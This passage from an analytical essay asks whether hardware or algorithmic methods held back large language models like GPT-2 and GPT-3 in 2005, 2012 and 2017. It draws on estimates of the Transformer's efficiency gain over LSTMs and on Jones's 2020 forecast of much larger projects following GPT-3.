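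Ho and colleagues estimated this from 231 published models. They started with the formula that Hoffmann's team used for Chinchilla, which predicts a model's error from its parameters N and training tokens D. They then let each parameter and token count for more as the years pass:

effective N = N × e^(a × years), effective D = D × e^(b × years)

Ho and colleagues estimate from the data that better methods halved the compute needed for a given result about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed would have fallen 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, though they warn that they never observed a gain of that size directly. They put the Transformer's own contribution at about 7-fold, with a wide interval of 3 to 46.

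Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and Transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million parameters, and found that the gap depends on scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, but 29 times as much to reach a better one. If the trend continues, the gap would be about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. By 2023 levels, the switch from LSTMs to the Transformer as people used it in 2020 would be worth 352-fold. The change in the balance between parameters and text that Chinchilla introduced adds a factor of 3.7, and all the other changes they counted add only 2.6:

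352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

They put the total at 3,360. Their result helps explain the rapid pace found in the earlier study. If the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with scale, a model from 2023 will look much more efficient than one from 2018 because it is larger, even without any new ideas in between.

The 352-fold figure is less reliable for large models because it extrapolates from networks thousands of times smaller than GPT-3. It is also very sensitive to the slope of the LSTM's curve, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. The estimate from published models covers larger networks but combines the effects of many differences between them. A 7-fold gain seems a fair low estimate, and 77-fold or 352-fold a high one.

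The table applies these factors at 25% utilisation. Its 2017 figures are for a cluster of 10,000 P100s, which would have cost $57 million at list price, or 3% of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue that year. The LSTM columns use factors of 7.2 and 77 for GPT-2, and 7.2 and 352 for GPT-3.

| Machine | GPT-2 | Equally good LSTM | GPT-3 | Equally good LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueGene/L, 2005 | 126 days | 2.5–27 years | 108 years | 780 years or more |
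| Titan, 2012 | 41 hours | 12–132 days | 1.5 years | 11–520 years |
| 10,000 P100s, 2017 | 6 hours | 2–19 days | 77 days | 1.5–74 years |

On the high estimate of the Transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, nobody could have trained an LSTM as good as GPT-3 even in 2020. It may still have been possible in principle. Gwern writes that even recurrent networks "probably would've worked" in place of GPT-3's Transformer, which he thinks is mostly just more efficient.

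The table also favors LSTMs by assuming that they could use the whole machine. A Transformer processes all the tokens of a training passage at once, while an LSTM processes them one at a time. To keep thousands of processors busy, an LSTM must therefore read thousands of passages in parallel and make fewer, larger adjustments to its weights. That was difficult with older training methods. When Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with the standard method from before Adam, they found it nearly impossible to scale up with more than 128 passages at a time. Other researchers have since made the older method work almost as well as Adam, but only with carefully chosen settings.

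### The cost of not knowing the answer

A team that does not know the right design also has to spend computing time on designs that fail. Cottier and colleagues estimate that experiments and failed attempts bring the total to up to four times the final run. At four times, the 126 days on BlueGene/L become 504. A team in 2005 would have needed even longer, because the estimate is based on teams that already knew they wanted a Transformer and roughly how to train it.

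Some discoveries require little computation but a lot of hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives the example of finding better ways to split a model across many chips. Testing such a method may not require training a whole model, but it does require many GPUs, so a laboratory with two gaming cards could not have learned how to train on 10,000.

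Small experiments can also give the wrong answer. Ho and colleagues note that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scale. A researcher who thought of the Transformer in 2005 might therefore have tested it on a workstation, seen no benefit and dropped it. This is good evidence for Brown and Fogelson's claim that methods depend on hardware. Fogelson also co-authored the scaling experiments.

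The results are much more extreme if we assume perfect hindsight. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that the open project nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks after three hours of training on eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs, at a cost of $73. At 40% utilisation, that is about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or one thirtieth of the 10²¹ assumed for GPT-2. The 64 gaming cards at Stanford in 2013 could have done as much arithmetic in eight days.

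So in one sense a university laboratory already had enough hardware for GPT-2 six years before OpenAI built it. But by the same essay's guess, better training text reduced the computation needed 8-fold, and better learning methods reduced it another 5-fold. Researchers found both improvements partly by training many larger models first. By this standard there is nearly always a hardware overhang, since people usually learn how to reduce the hardware a task needs after they have first done the task.

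### Which explanations fit 2005, 2012 and 2017?

In 2005, both hardware and methods were serious limits. GPT-3 would have been impossible to train. GPT-2 would have been possible only for a team with the Transformer, a good way to train it, and four months on BlueGene/L, a supercomputer the US government had bought for nuclear weapons research. With an LSTM, the final run alone would have taken at least two and a half years, and the experiments several times longer. BlueGene/L remained the world's fastest computer for less than three years after November 2005. Even a team convinced that large language models would work would have faced these limits, and nobody then had much reason to be convinced.

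By 2012, hardware was powerful enough to train a language model as good as GPT-2. Training an LSTM of that quality on the Titan supercomputer would have taken between 12 days and four and a half months and cost $0.6 million to $6.6 million. Experiments could have raised the cost to $26 million, which is a lot for a language model but not for a national science project. The obstacle was that no one who controlled such a machine had any reason to lend it for this purpose.

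Gwern points out that the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1998 that powerful enough supercomputers would exist well before AI researchers could use them, because their owners would reserve them for more prestigious sciences. He expected AI to have to wait until a machine costing about $1,000 was fast enough, and AlexNet's two cards cost that much. Hardware efficiency therefore still mattered in 2012, even though one large machine could have done the job, because it determined what researchers could try without first convincing anyone else.

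Training GPT-3 in 2012 would have taken the entire Titan supercomputer a year and a half with a Transformer, and at least a decade without one. The lack of methods such as the Transformer is enough to explain why nobody built it then.

Hardware cannot explain why GPT-2 and GPT-3 had not been built by 2017. Google's 2016 translation system, an LSTM, used 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is almost seven times GPT-2's compute and, on the low estimate of the Transformer's advantage, about what an LSTM would have needed to match GPT-2. Training GPT-3 would have taken 77 days on 10,000 P100s and used up about $6 million of the cards' value, or roughly $12 million with servers and networking. Gwern notes that, by OpenAI's original estimate, DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero in 2017 with half of GPT-3's compute.

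The Transformer was published in June 2017, so a lack of methods can explain little of the delay after that. If Google had started immediately and spent a year on experiments and engineering, it might have trained a model like GPT-3 in the second half of 2018, a year and a half to two years before OpenAI published GPT-3.

It was reasonable for Google not to try in 2017, although there was some evidence in favour. That year, Baidu published an early study of how error falls with scale, and Google's own researchers found steady gains from 300 million images. But both studies measured error rates at much smaller scales, and neither showed that a model trained to guess the next word would become useful for other tasks. Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws for language models only in January 2020. Dynomight's explanation is therefore the better one for 2017.

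Further evidence supports Gwern's explanation. In May 2019 NVIDIA reported that its quarterly data-centre revenue had shrunk to $634 million, and Quartz covered the news under the headline "The world has all the AI computing power it needs". Hardware was available and GPT-2 had come out three months earlier, but the largest companies were buying less. Even GPT-3 did not convince people immediately. In a review two years later, Gwern recalled that many researchers had first called it a disappointing paper and a waste of money, and that it had won a best-paper award half a year later.

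### Did projects a hundred times larger follow within months?

In July 2020, Jones predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies like Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". He estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent around $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, so they could afford a $1 billion project if executives came to see language models as a product rather than a curiosity. He put the hardware for GPT-3 at about 1% of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, which is slightly high but accurate enough for his argument.

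The forecast was wrong. The largest model of 2021, Megatron-Turing NLG, used 2.8 times as much compute as GPT-3. In early 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the leading models used around 10²⁵ FLOP, about 30 times as much as GPT-3. MIT FutureTech estimates around 10²⁶ FLOP for those of 2026, about 300 times as much. A hundredfold increase took roughly four years, close to the time it would have taken without any overhang at the existing growth rate of about fourfold a year.

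*Are we in an AI overhang?* lists several possible obstacles, including the supply of chips, the difficulty of networking hundreds of thousands of them, and the supply of text. A company could not have obtained enough chips in a few months, but it could have in a year or two. If it ordered early, it could probably have had the roughly 97,000 V100s within a year, for about as much as Jones thought a technology company might spend. Text was a bigger obstacle than he expected. He calculated that a model with 1,000 times the compute would need 10 trillion tokens, but by Chinchilla's ratio a model with only 100 times the compute would need that many. The web had enough text, though the largest collection any developer described before 2022 was less than a quarter of that size.

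Networking is the hardest obstacle to judge, because nobody had trained a single model on 100,000 chips. Jones himself thought that proving new methods for training at that scale might take longer than a few months. An attempt in 2021 could easily have wasted much of its hardware.

There was still an overhang in the sense that the money and chips for a much larger model existed. OpenAI could have done even a tenfold larger training run on its existing cluster with only more time, yet no developer published a run of that size in 2020 or 2021.

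Other companies responded to GPT-3 more cautiously than Jones expected, but faster than Gwern thought. In October 2020, Gwern took the lack of any published rival as a sign that other laboratories still dismissed scaling. DeepMind trained Gopher, using twice as much compute as GPT-3, before the end of that year but did not publish it until December 2021. Nine months after his forecast, Jones wrote that much less had happened than he had feared. He still believed that companies could run far larger projects, but the people who controlled the budgets had been much harder to convince than he had thought.
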